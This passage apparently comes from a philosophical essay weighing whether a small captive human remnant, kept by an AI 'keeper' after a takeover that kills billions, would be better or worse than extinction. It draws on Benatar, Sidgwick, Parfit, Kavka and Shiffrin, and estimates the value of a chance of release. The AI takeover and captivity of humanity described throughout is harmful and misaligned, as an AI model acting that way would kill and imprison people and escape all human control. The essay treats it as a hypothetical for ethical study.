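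A remnant would protect some projects much better than others. If the keeper spared the Faroe Islanders, a dying Faroese ballad singer could reasonably take comfort in knowing that others would still sing the ballads. A cancer researcher would find less comfort, since the keeper could presumably cure cancer already. Most people's projects depend on particular families, towns, religions or companies, and nearly all of these would disappear. The people in the remnant would benefit more, because they could expect their own children and customs to outlive them.

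**Pro-extinctionism.** For most people who think human extinction would be better than survival, a takeover that left a remnant would be worse than either peace or a voluntary end to the species. Billions of people would die violently, and the suffering that pro-extinctionists want to end would continue. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, so the best thing a remnant could do is stop having children. But he also thinks the last generation might be so badly off that a few extra births could be justified to phase the population out. A keeper that looked after old people well would remove most of the reason for those births.

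Some of these views would also lead people in a remnant to different decisions. If all 5,000 freely chose not to have children, nobody would suffer or die early, and on an equivalence view the end of the species wouldn't be bad. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. That judgement makes sense if humanity could otherwise survive for billions of years, but it is hard to accept for 5,000 captives whose descendants would never be free.

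### Children born into custody

A remnant could be worse than extinction if its members' lives were bad enough. A group of 5,000 with 80-year lives has about 62 births a year. After 10,000 years, 625,000 people would have lived in custody, more than 100 times as many as the takeover spared. None of them would have agreed to it, and most would never have known anyone who remembered life outside it.

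Roger Crisp, writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, asks whether it would be right to deflect an asteroid about to end all life, given how much suffering would follow if life went on. He uses a thought experiment by the philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which you judge an outcome by imagining living the lives of everybody it affects, one after another. For a remnant, this means asking whether you would choose to live all 625,000 lives or none. Many people would probably choose to live them if the keeper provided food, medicine, music and friends, but almost nobody would if it bred people for experiments or kept them in pain.

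Lack of consent can't settle the matter alone, because nobody consents to being born. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that it still matters. In one of her examples, a rich man who can't reach the people on an island drops gold bars on it from a plane. Most land safely, but one breaks somebody's arm. The injured person may be glad of the gold overall and still have a complaint, because the man imposed a serious risk on people who didn't need the money. Parents impose a similar risk on any child, and in a remnant they would know in advance that the child could never leave.

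The usual reply is that a person born in the remnant could not have been born anywhere else, so if their life is worth living, it is hard to say that being born made them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Gregory Kavka gave a version close to the case of a remnant. A couple who want no children agree to have one for a slaveholder, who pays them $50,000, which they spend on a yacht. The child wouldn't exist without the deal and might be glad to be alive, but most people think the couple did something wrong.

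Parents in a remnant would be in a much better moral position than Kavka's couple, since they wouldn't be selling their children and would have no freer place to raise them. The keeper would be in the slaveholder's position. It would wrong each child by holding them captive, and it could stop by letting them go. So the wrong is a strong reason for the keeper to free people, but a much weaker reason to think it would be better if they had never been born.

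People have faced similar choices and made different decisions. Some enslaved women in the American South chewed cotton root to avoid having children, in some cases because they didn't want a child to grow up as a slave. Many others had children and fought to keep their families together. We would be wrong to tell either group that they had misjudged what their children's lives would be worth.

Isolation alone doesn't seem to make life bad. The people of Tristan da Cunha, evacuated to Britain after the 1961 eruption, could have stayed there, but they voted 148 to 5 to go home. Unlike captives, though, the islanders had chosen their isolation and could leave again. People born into a remnant might also say they were content because they knew nothing else, or because the keeper had bred them to be docile. Their contentment would still be good for them, but it would be weak evidence that they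 had lost nothing.

### The chance of release

For someone who adds up welfare, almost all the value of a small remnant could come from the chance that its keeper later frees it. In the million-year example, if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the keeper releases the 5,000 people early on and that their descendants then recover fully, that chance is worth 0.1% of humanity's future. This is about 1,600 times the value of the captives' own lives, if every year of life counts equally.

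Nobody could be certain that a remnant's captivity was permanent, since a keeper might change its aims, lose a conflict with another AI, or trade with somebody who wanted humans to be free. But these possibilities don't show that release is likely.

The release argument also justifies too much. If captive lives were as bad as free lives are good, the same arithmetic would still make the remnant better than extinction as long as the chance of early release was more than about 1 in 1.6 million. Anyone who accepted this would condemn 62 million people to miserable lives over a million years for odds that most people would never accept in an ordinary decision. Greaves notes that people who give much more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness are less likely to think early extinction would be bad. They would also reject this conclusion.

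I would weigh the captives' own lives first and treat release as a bonus.
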